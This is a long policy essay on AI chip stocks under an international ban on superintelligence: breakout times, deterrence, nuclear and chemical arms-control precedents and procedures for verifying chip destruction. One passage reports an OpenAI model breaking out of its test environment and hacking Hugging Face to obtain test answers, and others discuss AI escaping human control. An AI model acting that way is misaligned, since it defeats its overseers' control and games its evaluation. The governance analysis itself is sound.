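But a reserve large enough to be useful in an emergency would also let its custodian cause one, because the same figures give the custodian's own breakout time. With 630,000 chips, it could build the dangerous system in six months, whether or not anyone else had cheated. If the reserve were small enough to keep the custodian's breakout time at two years, it could overtake only a defector that still needed two years or more, and the parties would then have time to try sanctions, sabotage or force first.

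The figures are probably too low. If secret research had cut the defector's requirement to 10^28 FLOP while everyone else still needed 10^29, the parties would need ten times as many chips, or 38 million in the last row. They might steal the defector's methods, but they could not count on it. They would also need researchers, and after ten years of a working ban, most of them would have moved to other jobs.

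If the parties did overtake the defector, they would have built a superintelligence in a hurry. They could instead try to stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and use it to find and disable the covert project. Plan A pauses at roughly this level, and Kokotajlo thinks people could probably control such systems with fairly ordinary techniques. This is a more sensible use of the retained chips than racing to superintelligence, but it is still risky, because AI at that level could also automate AI research, and governments in an emergency would be tempted to let it.

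### Whether anyone would believe a threat to resume

A government might keep chips as a deterrent, hoping never to use them. If a potential cheat expected the others to respond by restarting their own projects, it would expect to gain less from cheating and might not try.

Whether a threat to resume development deters anyone depends on what each side believes about superintelligence. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it, carrying out the threat would only add a second way for everyone to die, and a government that signed the ban for this reason has told the world it believes this. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent even if only Washington and Beijing had an efficient recipe for superintelligence and kept it from everyone else. Nobody who holds that view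 could credibly threaten to resume development.

The threat has more force if a careful project would be safer than a reckless one. Let *r* be the chance that the government's own project ends in catastrophe, *q* the chance that the covert project will reach superintelligence if nobody resumes, and *d* the chance that its success would be a catastrophe. If resuming would certainly beat the covert project, it is the smaller risk when

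*r* < *q* × *d*

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the world follows Plan A, and thinks AI would more likely than not escape human control under present racing conditions. If *r* is 15 per cent and *d* is 60 per cent, a government should resume once it thinks *q*, the covert project's chance of success, is above 25 per cent. But the 15 per cent figure assumes a decade of slow, open work, most of which an emergency restart would have to skip. If the hurry raised *r* to 50 per cent, *q* would have to exceed 83 per cent. If the risk were 95 per cent whoever built the superintelligence, resuming would never be the smaller risk.

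Governments may not calculate this way. Leaders who think living under a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as extinction would set *d* at 100 per cent. With *r* at 50 per cent, they would then resume as soon as the covert project seemed more likely than not to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and expect that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A threat to resume might therefore be believable even when carrying it out would be a terrible decision.

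Scher and colleagues write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. They present this as a way the agreement could fail, not as a method of deterrence. In a post on states outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, says more bluntly that if other countries learned that someone was racing for superintelligence, they would probably try to sabotage the project. But it adds that if those countries had their own hardware and were not certain they could stop the project, they might leave the agreement and join the race.

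Chips kept as a deterrent would therefore make the agreement more sensitive to false alarms. Each government with a reserve would have to decide how to respond to every credible rumour of a covert project, knowing that the others were deciding too. Forethought makes this objection to the much larger stocks in Plan A, where one project could have superintelligence within a week of starting in secret, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to start first. A large reserve could cause a race even if nobody had cheated, though a small sealed one would give governments less reason to panic.

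It is also hard to deter a project that expects to stay hidden. The threat to resume development matters to a defector only if the others are likely to discover its project in time, and if they do, they may have better options than racing it, such as bombing it. The threat adds the most when they know a project exists but cannot find or reach it.

A shared fear of superintelligence would not guarantee that a deal holds. One participant in the launch discussion asked what would keep a deal stable once both governments could secretly run a superintelligence. The deal would hold if each government was so convinced of the danger that it refused to run one even though the other might. The participant thought this was possible but would take much stronger conviction than a verified deal needs. A government deciding whether to respond to a covert project with restraint would face the same problem.

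### The nuclear debate about deterrence by rearmament

Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about whether the ability to rebuild a weapon can deter others from building it. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that states dismantle all their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to make new ones. A state that secretly kept or built a few bombs would know that its victims could soon rearm and retaliate. Schell also wanted to permit defences against nuclear attack, which might protect countries from a small hidden arsenal while they rearmed.

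In the 1990s the political scientist Michael Mazarr developed a similar idea, virtual nuclear arsenals. States would keep the parts of their weapons but store them separately under monitoring, so that nobody had a bomb ready to use. A sealed reserve of AI chips resembles Mazarr's proposal. Destroying the chips but keeping the factories and designs would be closer to Schell's. The parties could still threaten to resume, but they would need months or years to carry out the threat.

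In a 2009 essay for *Daedalus*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries would be very nervous in a world without nuclear weapons. He described a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to attack one another's nuclear facilities first. Any crisis could start a race to rearm, because whoever got the first few bombs could coerce the others or strike before they were ready. The political scientist Charles Glaser had made a similar case against disarmament in *Survival* in 1998. He argued that a few extra bombs give a state little advantage over a rival with a large, well-protected arsenal, but an enormous advantage when nobody else has any. Disarmament would also be least stable when relations between the great powers turned bad, which is when they would need it most.

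This closely resembles the relative-advantage argument about chips, and it supports the worry that a hidden stock would matter more after everyone else had disarmed. But Schelling and Glaser concluded that states were safer with working nuclear weapons than with only the means to rebuild them. The equivalent for AI would be to let every major power have superintelligence, which a ban is meant to prevent. Their criticism applies equally to a sealed reserve and to destruction, since governments with reserves would be preparing to reopen their own and attack everyone else's.

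The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. When a victim rebuilds its nuclear arsenal, deterrence can return, because the bombs on both sides do nothing until someone fires them. A second superintelligence would not offset the first if neither government could control its own. States also know how to make nuclear weapons and can estimate how long rebuilding would take, but nobody knows how long it would take to build a superintelligence. The first superintelligence might also act before rivals could respond. If Forethought is right that a well-equipped project could finish within a week, rivals would have little time even to restart their chips.

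Another difference from Schell's world favours destroying chips. In his world, nobody would have nuclear weapons to use against a state that cheated by building them. Under a ban on superintelligence, states would keep their armies, air forces and nuclear weapons, so they could punish or stop a cheat without building superintelligence themselves. They would have to act early, because advanced AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, might be able to find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers and so remove the threat of retaliation.

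### Defending with existing models

Retained chips could do defensive work without any new training. Existing models can search software for flaws so that people can fix them, help biologists recognise and treat a new disease, and go through far more satellite images, customs records and electricity data than human analysts could.

It also takes fewer chips. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. If it uses 100 billion weights at a time, that is 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could in principle produce 2,000 tokens a second, enough to run 20 copies of the model at 100 tokens a second each. Chips often run models much more slowly than this because they spend time waiting for memory. Even at a tenth of the rate, 10,000 chips could run 20,000 copies around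 the clock. On the earlier assumptions, the same 10,000 chips would need 32 years to build a banned system. A defensive stock could therefore be small enough to add little to anyone's ability to break out, at least until algorithms improved a great deal.

These chips would have to be running before the attack, because a patch is useful only after people have installed it, and finding a covert project may take years. Sealed chips would be of little help, so anyone who wants retained chips for defence should want a modest number running under inspection.

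Existing models are capable enough for this to matter in cybersecurity. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to its test. Defenders can also use such a model to find flaws. A ban might give them a new advantage, because they could keep fixing old software for years while nobody lawfully trained a stronger model for attacks.

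Defences might not be ready in time. Scher and colleagues think people might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but they expect attackers to have capable AI before then. They also think it very likely that advanced AI would lead to at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against in time. Their example is biological weapons, where attack may be much easier than defence, and Kokotajlo makes the same exception. AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

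Existing models would probably be most useful for defence while the covert project's AI was still about as capable as they were. As the project improved, each copy of its AI would become more capable than each defending copy, so having more defending copies would help less. Against a true superintelligence, today's models might not help at all. Their most valuable use may therefore be finding the project early. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest using AI to inspect data centres. It could read the code and commands on site and report only whether the owner was building a forbidden model, which would protect commercial and military secrets better than a human inspector could. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible.

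### Chips in a bargain

A government can bargain with chips by offering to let other countries use them or by offering to give them up.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal relies on the first way to attract members. Countries that joined the agreement could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Countries that stayed out would get no chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. These terms could be a real incentive for a country with few chips of its own. The coalition would have less to offer if it had destroyed all the chips, though it could still offer trade, money and security guarantees.

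Offering to give up chips might help when two governments suspect each other. One could agree to destroy part of its declared stock if the other opened a suspicious site or handed over chips it had failed to declare. A state with no chips left could not make that trade. Article XI of the MIRI draft also lets the executive council require a violator to surrender AI hardware, which would be a useful penalty for a member caught breaking the rules in a declared data centre.

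Neither kind of bargain seems likely to stop a government that is determined to build superintelligence. If it thinks it is two years from the most powerful technology in history, it will not give that up for access to AI services. Chips are useful in bargaining mostly for keeping hesitant countries in the agreement, and the chips that do this are the ones running services people want. Idle chips would be useful mainly as something to trade away.

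### Responses that need few or no chips

Under the MIRI draft, members would try to stop a defector with sanctions or force rather than with a reserve of chips. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or about to start. These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its hardware. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member taking protective action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, keep its action proportionate, and end it once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory or use the article as an excuse for regime change. The other members would promise not to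 retaliate.

Sanctions have a discouraging record. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues accept that heavy sanctions were not enough to stop it. Sanctions also work slowly, and a defector might need only a year or two. Sanctions are better suited to keeping chips and equipment from a country that has not yet built much.

Sabotage and force have delayed weapons programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States struck nine days later. That both countries attacked again after fifteen years suggests that governments should expect to repeat such action. Repeated attacks could still succeed under a ban if each one delayed the defector for longer than it needed to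 recover its chips and people. But a state that had already copied its model weights to several places could lose a data centre and keep much of its progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of such attacks already restrains the great powers, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project before it finished, so no state should expect such a bid to succeed. The attacks would begin with spying and move on to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems could follow, then strikes on data centres, and at the extreme a wider conflict. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear to one another in advance and build data centres far from cities. It rejects a voluntary moratorium, arguing that states would break a treaty without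 verification and the threat of force. The MIRI draft has both, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear.

MAIM needs no reserve of chips, though some AI would help in preparing cyberattacks. Its main weakness against a covert project is that attackers have to know where the project is. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody could safely hide a bid for dominance underground, because a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. But their argument is about the world's largest supercomputers, and they acknowledge that smaller underground sites are much easier to cool. A hundred thousand chips is a small fraction of what the leading companies use. In the Plan A scenario, China puts its covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station, where its electricity use is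 easier to explain.

The threat may also be too easy to trigger. According to the paper, a state should expect an attack if any one rival finds its project unacceptably dangerous. A government could attack an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake, or attack a competitor on purpose and call it self-defence. The MIRI draft includes a review by the executive council to prevent this, but the review comes after the attack, and the United States and China could each use a veto to protect themselves. The council must also agree unanimously to any surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own site, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence to decide whether to attack.

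Destroying most of the declared chips would make these decisions easier. When thousands of large data centres are lawfully running AI, an accuser has to show what a particular one is doing. If only a few approved sites remained, finding any other large collection of AI chips would prove a violation. Other governments could check the accusation more easily, and the accused would find it harder to claim that it had only been running a chatbot.

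None of this removes the danger of attacking a nuclear-armed state. The promise in Article XII not to retaliate would do little to prevent retaliation if the target thought the attack was the start of a war, and each government would have to ask whether stopping a project that might succeed was worth risking nuclear war. The chip-free responses look weakest against a covert project deep underground in China, Russia or the United States, and leaders who still had a large reserve of chips would be most tempted to use it in that case.

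## Destroying the chips and how far that binds states

The simplest argument for destroying AI chips is that a government that has destroyed its chips cannot use them in a crisis. This restrains honest members of a ban as well as cheats.

Destroying chips can greatly lengthen breakout time. If a banned system takes 10^28 FLOP, the United States could do the computing in about three days with the 36 million H100-equivalents it might seize. With only 36,000, it would need almost nine years. Inspection alone cannot add this much time, because inspectors cannot stop a seizure.

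A government can also expel inspectors. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, Russia suspended New START in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors to visit its facilities, and talks on a successor treaty have yet to begin. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. If chips were kept intact under a ban lasting decades, somebody would have to guard and count them throughout, whereas inspectors would need only one visit to confirm that a chip had been shredded.

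Governments could also withdraw from the ban lawfully. A parliament frightened by a recession or a war might vote to leave, and every stored chip could be used again as soon as the notice period ended. If the chips had been destroyed, the country would first have to build new ones, and the government that started the work might lose office before it was finished.

Intact chips would also tempt people who took no part in the negotiations, such as coup leaders, an invading army or thieves with an accomplice inside. An AI system that escaped its operators could act only while some computer was running it, so it would have fewer places to run in a world without large data centres.

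Destroying the chips would end most of what people now do with AI, though states could keep a few thousand for defence and other important work.

### Closing the factories as well

Destroying chips achieves little if a factory can replace them within months. The campaigners who want to dismantle the compute supply chain would therefore close the factories too, which they think is feasible because few places can make advanced chips. TSMC leads, Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind, and SMIC, China's best manufacturer, is further back. TSMC relies on ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits, and ASML relies on optics from the German company Zeiss. Most of the very pure quartz that the industry uses in melting silicon also comes from one area, around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

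The campaigner who named the proposal argues that no single TSMC employee knows enough to reproduce the company's process, and that this is why Chinese industrial spies have failed there after succeeding in other industries. If that is right, disbanding TSMC would destroy knowledge that nobody could recover from the company's drawings. One participant in the discussion of Plan A suggested also destroying the equipment that makes the lithography machines and dispersing the teams that know how to use it.

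Somebody would then have to make sure the engineers did not secretly regroup. The campaigner accepts that this might mean monitoring people who had worked in the industry, but considers that far milder than the mass surveillance governments might otherwise adopt. If dangerous AI arrived suddenly and killed many people, governments might even bomb data centres in a panic, which could lead to a world war.

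Another participant proposed stopping production of lithography machines, retiring the existing ones over some years, and letting the stock of chips shrink as they wore out. Companies would find this easier to accept, but the stock would shrink very slowly, and algorithms could improve much faster. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the stock would take nearly seven years to halve and 44 years to fall to 1 per cent of its original size.

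The hardest political problem is probably Taiwan. Many people there call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because they believe the world's dependence on it makes a Chinese invasion less likely. The proposal would have Taiwan give up that protection under a deal led by the United States and China, which claims the island as its own. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for AI. But Taiwan loses little by admitting nuclear inspectors. It would surely want security guarantees before it closed TSMC, and it might not believe them.

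### What happens to the chips if the ban collapses

Forethought worries about "dry tinder", the chips that accumulate during a slowdown. From about 2030, Plan A holds AI software just short of the point where AI could rapidly improve itself, while companies keep adding chips. By Forethought's reading of the plan's figures, the world's computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes the eventual intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than it would have been at the start, so a process that might have taken a year, long enough for people to notice and react, would take two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and would take perhaps a single day.

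A slowdown that collapses can leave the world worse off than no slowdown. By the time it collapsed, more companies and countries would have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear. Plan A also requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those that regulators consider too dangerous to use, so a defector could start using all the forbidden ones at once.

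How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Forethought notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster cannot raise the risk much. The extra chips do the most harm if the original risk was around 10 per cent and a shortage of computing would otherwise have prevented an explosion. So the argument should worry moderates more than the pessimists who usually support a ban. Pessimists have a different reason to destroy chips, which is to delay the explosion.

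A ban that froze the stock of chips would avoid much of this problem. Fifty million chips would be no faster after ten years in storage, though they could do more if researchers had found better algorithms in the meantime. The dry tinder objection is therefore weaker against sealed chips than against Plan A.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much time destruction would add. If ten times as many chips make an explosion five times faster, a tenth as many should make it five times slower. An explosion that would take a year with the full stock would take only about 20 months if the parties destroyed half of it, five years if they destroyed 90 per cent, and 25 years if they destroyed 99 per cent. Nobody has tested the rule in either direction, and a country with working factories could add chips long before the 25 years ended.

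These calculations matter because the agreement could well fail. *Deal Decline*, a supplement the AI Futures Project published alongside Plan A, estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within its first ten years, according to one of the plan's authors. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would be just under 7 per cent, and the chance of failure would reach 75 per cent after 20 years and 87.5 per cent after 30. The yearly risk might well fall as governments got used to the arrangement, or rise as memories of the original danger faded. The estimate is also a judgement about slowdowns in general, and a ban that had destroyed its chips might be more or less stable.

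The same author thinks the estimate counts against a complete shutdown. A shutdown that collapsed after ten years might have used up the political support for caution and produced little knowledge about safety, leaving everyone to race again. But this assumes the chips would still exist. The participant who suggested destroying the lithography equipment was answering this objection. If most chips and factories were gone, a collapse would start a long rebuilding effort that other governments could see and try to stop.

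The author puts the risk of breakdown at 50 per cent and the risk of a covert project at 20 per cent, and expects breakdown to turn out only slightly less badly than a covert project. On these estimates, breakdown is the larger danger, and it is also the one that destroying chips reduces most. Someone who reversed the two estimates would have a good reason to keep more chips.

Forethought suggests banning new chips and new factories at first, rather than destroying existing chips, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved too risky, governments could easily add more chips later. Removing them would be much harder, because owners fight to keep valuable property. Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls on its chips as a warning. The argument also favours destroying chips early, since the owners of the 200 million H100-equivalents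 that Plan A projects for 2029 would resist harder than the owners of today's 50 million.

### How long destruction binds a government

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained how someone can gain by giving up a choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. The commitment works only if the enemy can see it and the army cannot quickly undo it.

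Destroying chips in front of inspectors meets both conditions for a while, but its purpose is to make a government less dangerous to its rivals, whereas the army gains by becoming more dangerous to its enemy. Becoming less dangerous helps only if the rivals were racing because they were afraid of that government. A rival that wanted to dominate the world would welcome the change. The commitment is therefore most useful between governments that would both prefer not to race but do not trust each other, and it is safest if they destroy their chips together.

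A government may also want to bind its successors, or itself in a weaker moment. Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) gives the example of a smoker who grinds up a packet of cigarettes in disgust and three hours later is looking for a shop that is still open. Destroying the chips while the factories keep running would be similar, because it would delay a government that changed its mind only until it could get more chips.

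Destroying the chips binds a state only for as long as it would take to rebuild them. If the chip factories are still running, that might be months, which is too short to outlast a war scare or a change of president. If the factories were destroyed too, it might be ten years, which is two and a half American presidential terms or two Chinese five-year plans. A government that wanted to rebuild would then have to persuade its successors to keep funding a project that might not be finished while any of them was in office.

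Even a long rebuild time would shrink over the years. Designs would survive on hard drives, and retired engineers could train new engineers. If governments left the data centre buildings standing, with their power lines and cooling, new chips could go straight into them. Chipmakers would probably keep improving the processors in phones and laptops, unless the agreement restricted them, and those skills would help anyone who went back to making AI chips. The parties would have to re-estimate the rebuild time every few years, as they would the breakout time.

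Some countries could also rebuild faster than others. The United States would give up the most chips, because it has the most, but its companies design them and its allies control most of the supply chain. China would give up far fewer and has weaker chip factories, though all the important ones are on its own territory. A Chinese negotiator might fear that the United States would rebuild within a year of the deal collapsing. An American negotiator might fear that China would rebuild while Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to help the United States do the same. Closing the factories would narrow these differences, but much of the burden would fall on countries that had little say in the deal.

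### The procedure for destroying chips

Rivals would accept destruction as a commitment only if they could check it. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, given by a co-author of the MIRI draft, compares decommissioning a data centre with giving up nuclear weapons under the START treaties, where each side wanted to make sure the other was following the rules.

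Inspectors would first count the chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member would declare its chips in a register listing their location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where they exist, and how they are connected. Members would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could add their own tags to the chips so they could recognise each one when it arrived to be destroyed.

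Counting the declared chips is a large but manageable job. Suppose the 50 million H100-equivalents consist of 20 million physical processors, many of them newer and faster than the H100. If an inspector needed one minute to check each, the count would take about 330,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 200 people. Finding undeclared chips is much harder, and inspectors would learn nothing about them from even a perfect count of the declared ones.

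Unless the parties destroyed the chips on site, they would then have to move them. Under the MIRI draft, a member must give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. The technical body must approve the transfer and can demand records showing who had the chips at every stage, and inspectors may watch. A lorry carrying a few thousand of the fastest chips would be a tempting target, so it would be safer to disable them before they left the building, for example by drilling through each processor.

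The draft leaves the method of destruction to a technical annex that nobody has written. Removing a cable or wiping the software would not be enough. An AI chip is a package that combines the processor with stacks of very fast memory, mounted on a board with parts that supply its power. Industrial shredders can reduce all of this to fragments, and a smelter can then recover the metals. A chip is easier and safer to destroy than a nuclear warhead or a shell full of nerve gas.

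Salvage is a more likely way to cheat. The chips' fast memory is expensive and hard to make, and a state that removed it before shredding could use it to build new chips sooner. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to reuse or sell parts from decommissioned chips without permission. They would also treat a broken, surplus or decommissioned chip as a working one until the technical body had arranged for its destruction to be certified. Members could not destroy chips without supervision, even in good faith.

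This rule closes a large gap. If 5 per cent of 50 million chips broke down each year, owners would report 2.5 million failures a year, ten times Plan A's median estimate of what China could hide. A state that could write off chips on its own word could build up a covert stock by reporting working chips as broken. The same rule should cover fires, floods and thefts, which would otherwise become convenient explanations for missing chips.

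Finally, inspectors would have to confirm that the objects being shredded were the chips on the register. They could pick some at random and run a test program on them. If 1 per cent of a consignment were dummies, 300 random tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent were dummies, the same chance would require about 3,000 tests. Once the inspectors were satisfied, they would record the result in a destruction certificate, and each government could check the certificates against the register and the manufacturers' sales records.

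Inspectors could look for several warning signs before they had proof of cheating. One site might report far more breakdowns than others with the same equipment. A member might keep offering its oldest chips for destruction while its newest stayed in use, which is a reason to measure progress in H100-equivalents. Certificates might fall behind deliveries, or power and cooling bills might continue for a supposedly empty building. None would be conclusive, but several together would justify a surprise inspection.

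### Instalments and payment

No government would destroy everything first and hope that its rival followed, so the usual solution is to destroy in matched instalments and check after each one. A member can then stop if another falls behind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, required its members to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten.

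Destroying equal percentages of declared chips would have unequal effects if one side had a hidden stock. In the table's scenario, the United States begins with 36 million declared H100-equivalents, and China begins with 5 million declared and another 250,000 hidden, which is Plan A's median estimate. The times are how long each side would take to perform 10^28 FLOP.

| Share of declared chips destroyed | United States has left | Time it needs | China has left, including hidden chips | Time it needs |
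|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 million | 3 days | 5.25 million | 22 days |
| 90% | 3.6 million | 1 month | 750,000 | 5 months |
| 99% | 360,000 | 11 months | 300,000 | 13 months |
| 99.9% | 36,000 | 9 years | 255,000 | 15 months |

If China had hidden chips, the United States would stay ahead through the first 99 per cent of the destruction and then fall far behind. American officials would therefore have most to fear from the last instalments, which also lengthen breakout times the most. Chinese officials could have the same worry about hidden American chips. Both governments might agree to the early instalments quickly and then spend years searching for hidden chips before they dared to finish.

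The United States and China could also aim for equal stocks instead of equal percentages. If each kept 500,000 H100-equivalents, the United States would destroy nearly 99 per cent of its chips and China 90 per cent. China would prefer this, but the United States would be giving up a lead of about seven to one and would want something in return, such as wider access for its inspectors in China.

The owners would also want payment. In the United States, the government can take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, and Scher and colleagues mention this power as a possible way to move chips into monitored sites. At their 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the world's 50 million H100-equivalents would cost nearly $1.6 trillion, with the American share at about $1.1 trillion. The true figure should be lower, because newer chips provide more computing for the money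 and old ones lose value. The owners and the government would argue about whether to use the price before the ban or after it, when the chips would be worth much less.

The campaigners' proposed buybacks would bring in undeclared chips from companies, universities and smugglers, who care about money, but would do little about a government's own covert project. Governments would have to close the chip factories or control their output before making the offer, or people would buy new chips to sell back.

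### What happened when states destroyed weapons

States have destroyed large numbers of valuable weapons by agreement. The Washington conference on naval arms opened in November 1921 with an American proposal that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, some in service and others still under construction. The plan came to nearly 1.9 million tons, counting new British ships on which work had barely begun, and the United States offered 45 per cent of that tonnage. The 1922 treaty changed some details but kept most of the plan. It lists by name the ships to be scrapped, as Scher and colleagues note.

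Its rules gave navies six months to make most of the condemned ships unfit for war, by removing guns and other essential equipment, and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Disabling chips on site before shipping them to a shredder would follow the same principle. But the treaty also let navies convert a few unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. An agreement on AI chips could make a similar mistake if it let owners convert hardware to an approved use that later turned out to be dangerous.

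Japan's case also shows how long destruction can bind a state. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, and its obligations ended at the end of 1936. It laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941. The treaty and its successor had kept Japan from building battleships for about 15 years, and it then took Japan almost five more to commission a new one. But Japan had kept its shipyards and naval architects, and its rivals knew it had left the treaty but did not stop it from rebuilding.

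The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty removed a whole class of missiles. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, each while the other's inspectors watched, so the state with the larger stock will sometimes accept the larger loss. The treaty also let both sides remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles. Letting states salvage the processors and memory from AI chips in the same way would defeat the purpose of destroying the chips.

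The United States left the INF treaty on 2 August 2019, after years of accusing Russia of violating it. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. It could move so quickly because it adapted a ship-launched missile, which the treaty had never covered. Factories that kept making advanced processors for phones and laptops could likewise help a state resume making AI chips, though that would probably take longer than 16 days.

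The largest programme of supervised destruction was for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agent when the United States finished in July 2023. That was 26 years after the convention took effect and 16 years after the original deadline. Chips should take much less time, because destroying them doesn't involve burning nerve gas safely near towns. The convention also covered factories, and Scher and colleagues report that members have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 declared production facilities.

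The declarations were not always honest. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible. Even so, removing the declared weapons left the government with far fewer to use. A small hidden stock of AI chips could be more dangerous than a hidden stock of chemical weapons, because its owner could use the chips to build something much more powerful.

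## Keeping the chips under inspection and allowing a lawful return

A state that keeps its chips can run them on permitted work under inspection, or switch them off and seal them. The MIRI draft favors inspected use, with shutdown as the fallback where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Under either option, the state could easily resume AI development, lawfully or unlawfully.

### Running permitted work under watch

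The draft gives members 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Large data centres, which hold most of the capacity, could stay where they are, and companies could keep owning them. A university with a few dozen chips might send them to a bigger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues also sketch a staggered timetable, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for sites above 10,000. That would put the most dangerous sites under watch first, but it would give states more time to hide smaller clusters.

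Inspectors would then stay on site. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the inspectors could rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. Cameras and instruments would record power, heat and network traffic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Keeping two people on duty day and night takes a staff of about ten, so the roughly 60 giant data centres that Epoch AI counted would need about 600 inspectors. Employing them would cost little compared with the value of the chips. The thousands of smaller sites would cost more per chip to watch, so the draft lets its technical body order members to merge them.

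The technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data, which would slow training across many pods of chips far more than running a model within one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a pod of 128 chips with fast links inside it and a very slow link to everything else. If 128 H100s ran a model with 100 billion weights, they would send out at most about a megabyte of text a second, which a 10-megabit link can carry. To train one such model across many pods, each pod would have to send out about 200 gigabytes of corrections to the weights after every step. That would take nearly two days over the same link, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 500 years.

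Two things weaken this limit. First, researchers at Google DeepMind have trained small models while exchanging corrections 500 times less often, and at that rate the 500 years would shrink to one. The draft therefore bans further research on such methods. Second, a single pod of 128 H100s could reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP in about three months with no outside link, so inspectors would still have to know what was happening inside each pod.

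Owners would keep their income from running existing models but could no longer use chips for AI research and development, which takes up roughly half of the world's stock in Plan A's scenario. Those chips would need another permitted use. If there were none, the parties would have to decide whether to seal or destroy them.

If inspectors had removed the fast cables and switches from a running data centre, its operator would have to find and install replacements before starting a large run. Removal is an inexpensive way for the parties to delay such a run by days or weeks, provided they store or destroy the equipment elsewhere.

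### Sealing the chips as a reserve

To create a reserve, inspectors would count the chips, test a sample, disconnect the power, seal the racks and doors, and install cameras and meters. They would then only have to check that the hall was drawing almost no power. If a state secretly switched on 1 per cent of a hall of 100,000 H100s, the hall would draw about 1.3 megawatts, as much as a thousand American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for this reason, and because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

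A meter cannot show that the racks still hold working chips. A state might swap some for dummies before the sealing, or through a back wall afterwards, so inspectors would have to open a few racks at random each year and test the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has long done similar work and has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. The MIRI draft instead relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre found that arms control treaties most often have states inspect each other. The two governments could copy the IAEA's methods.

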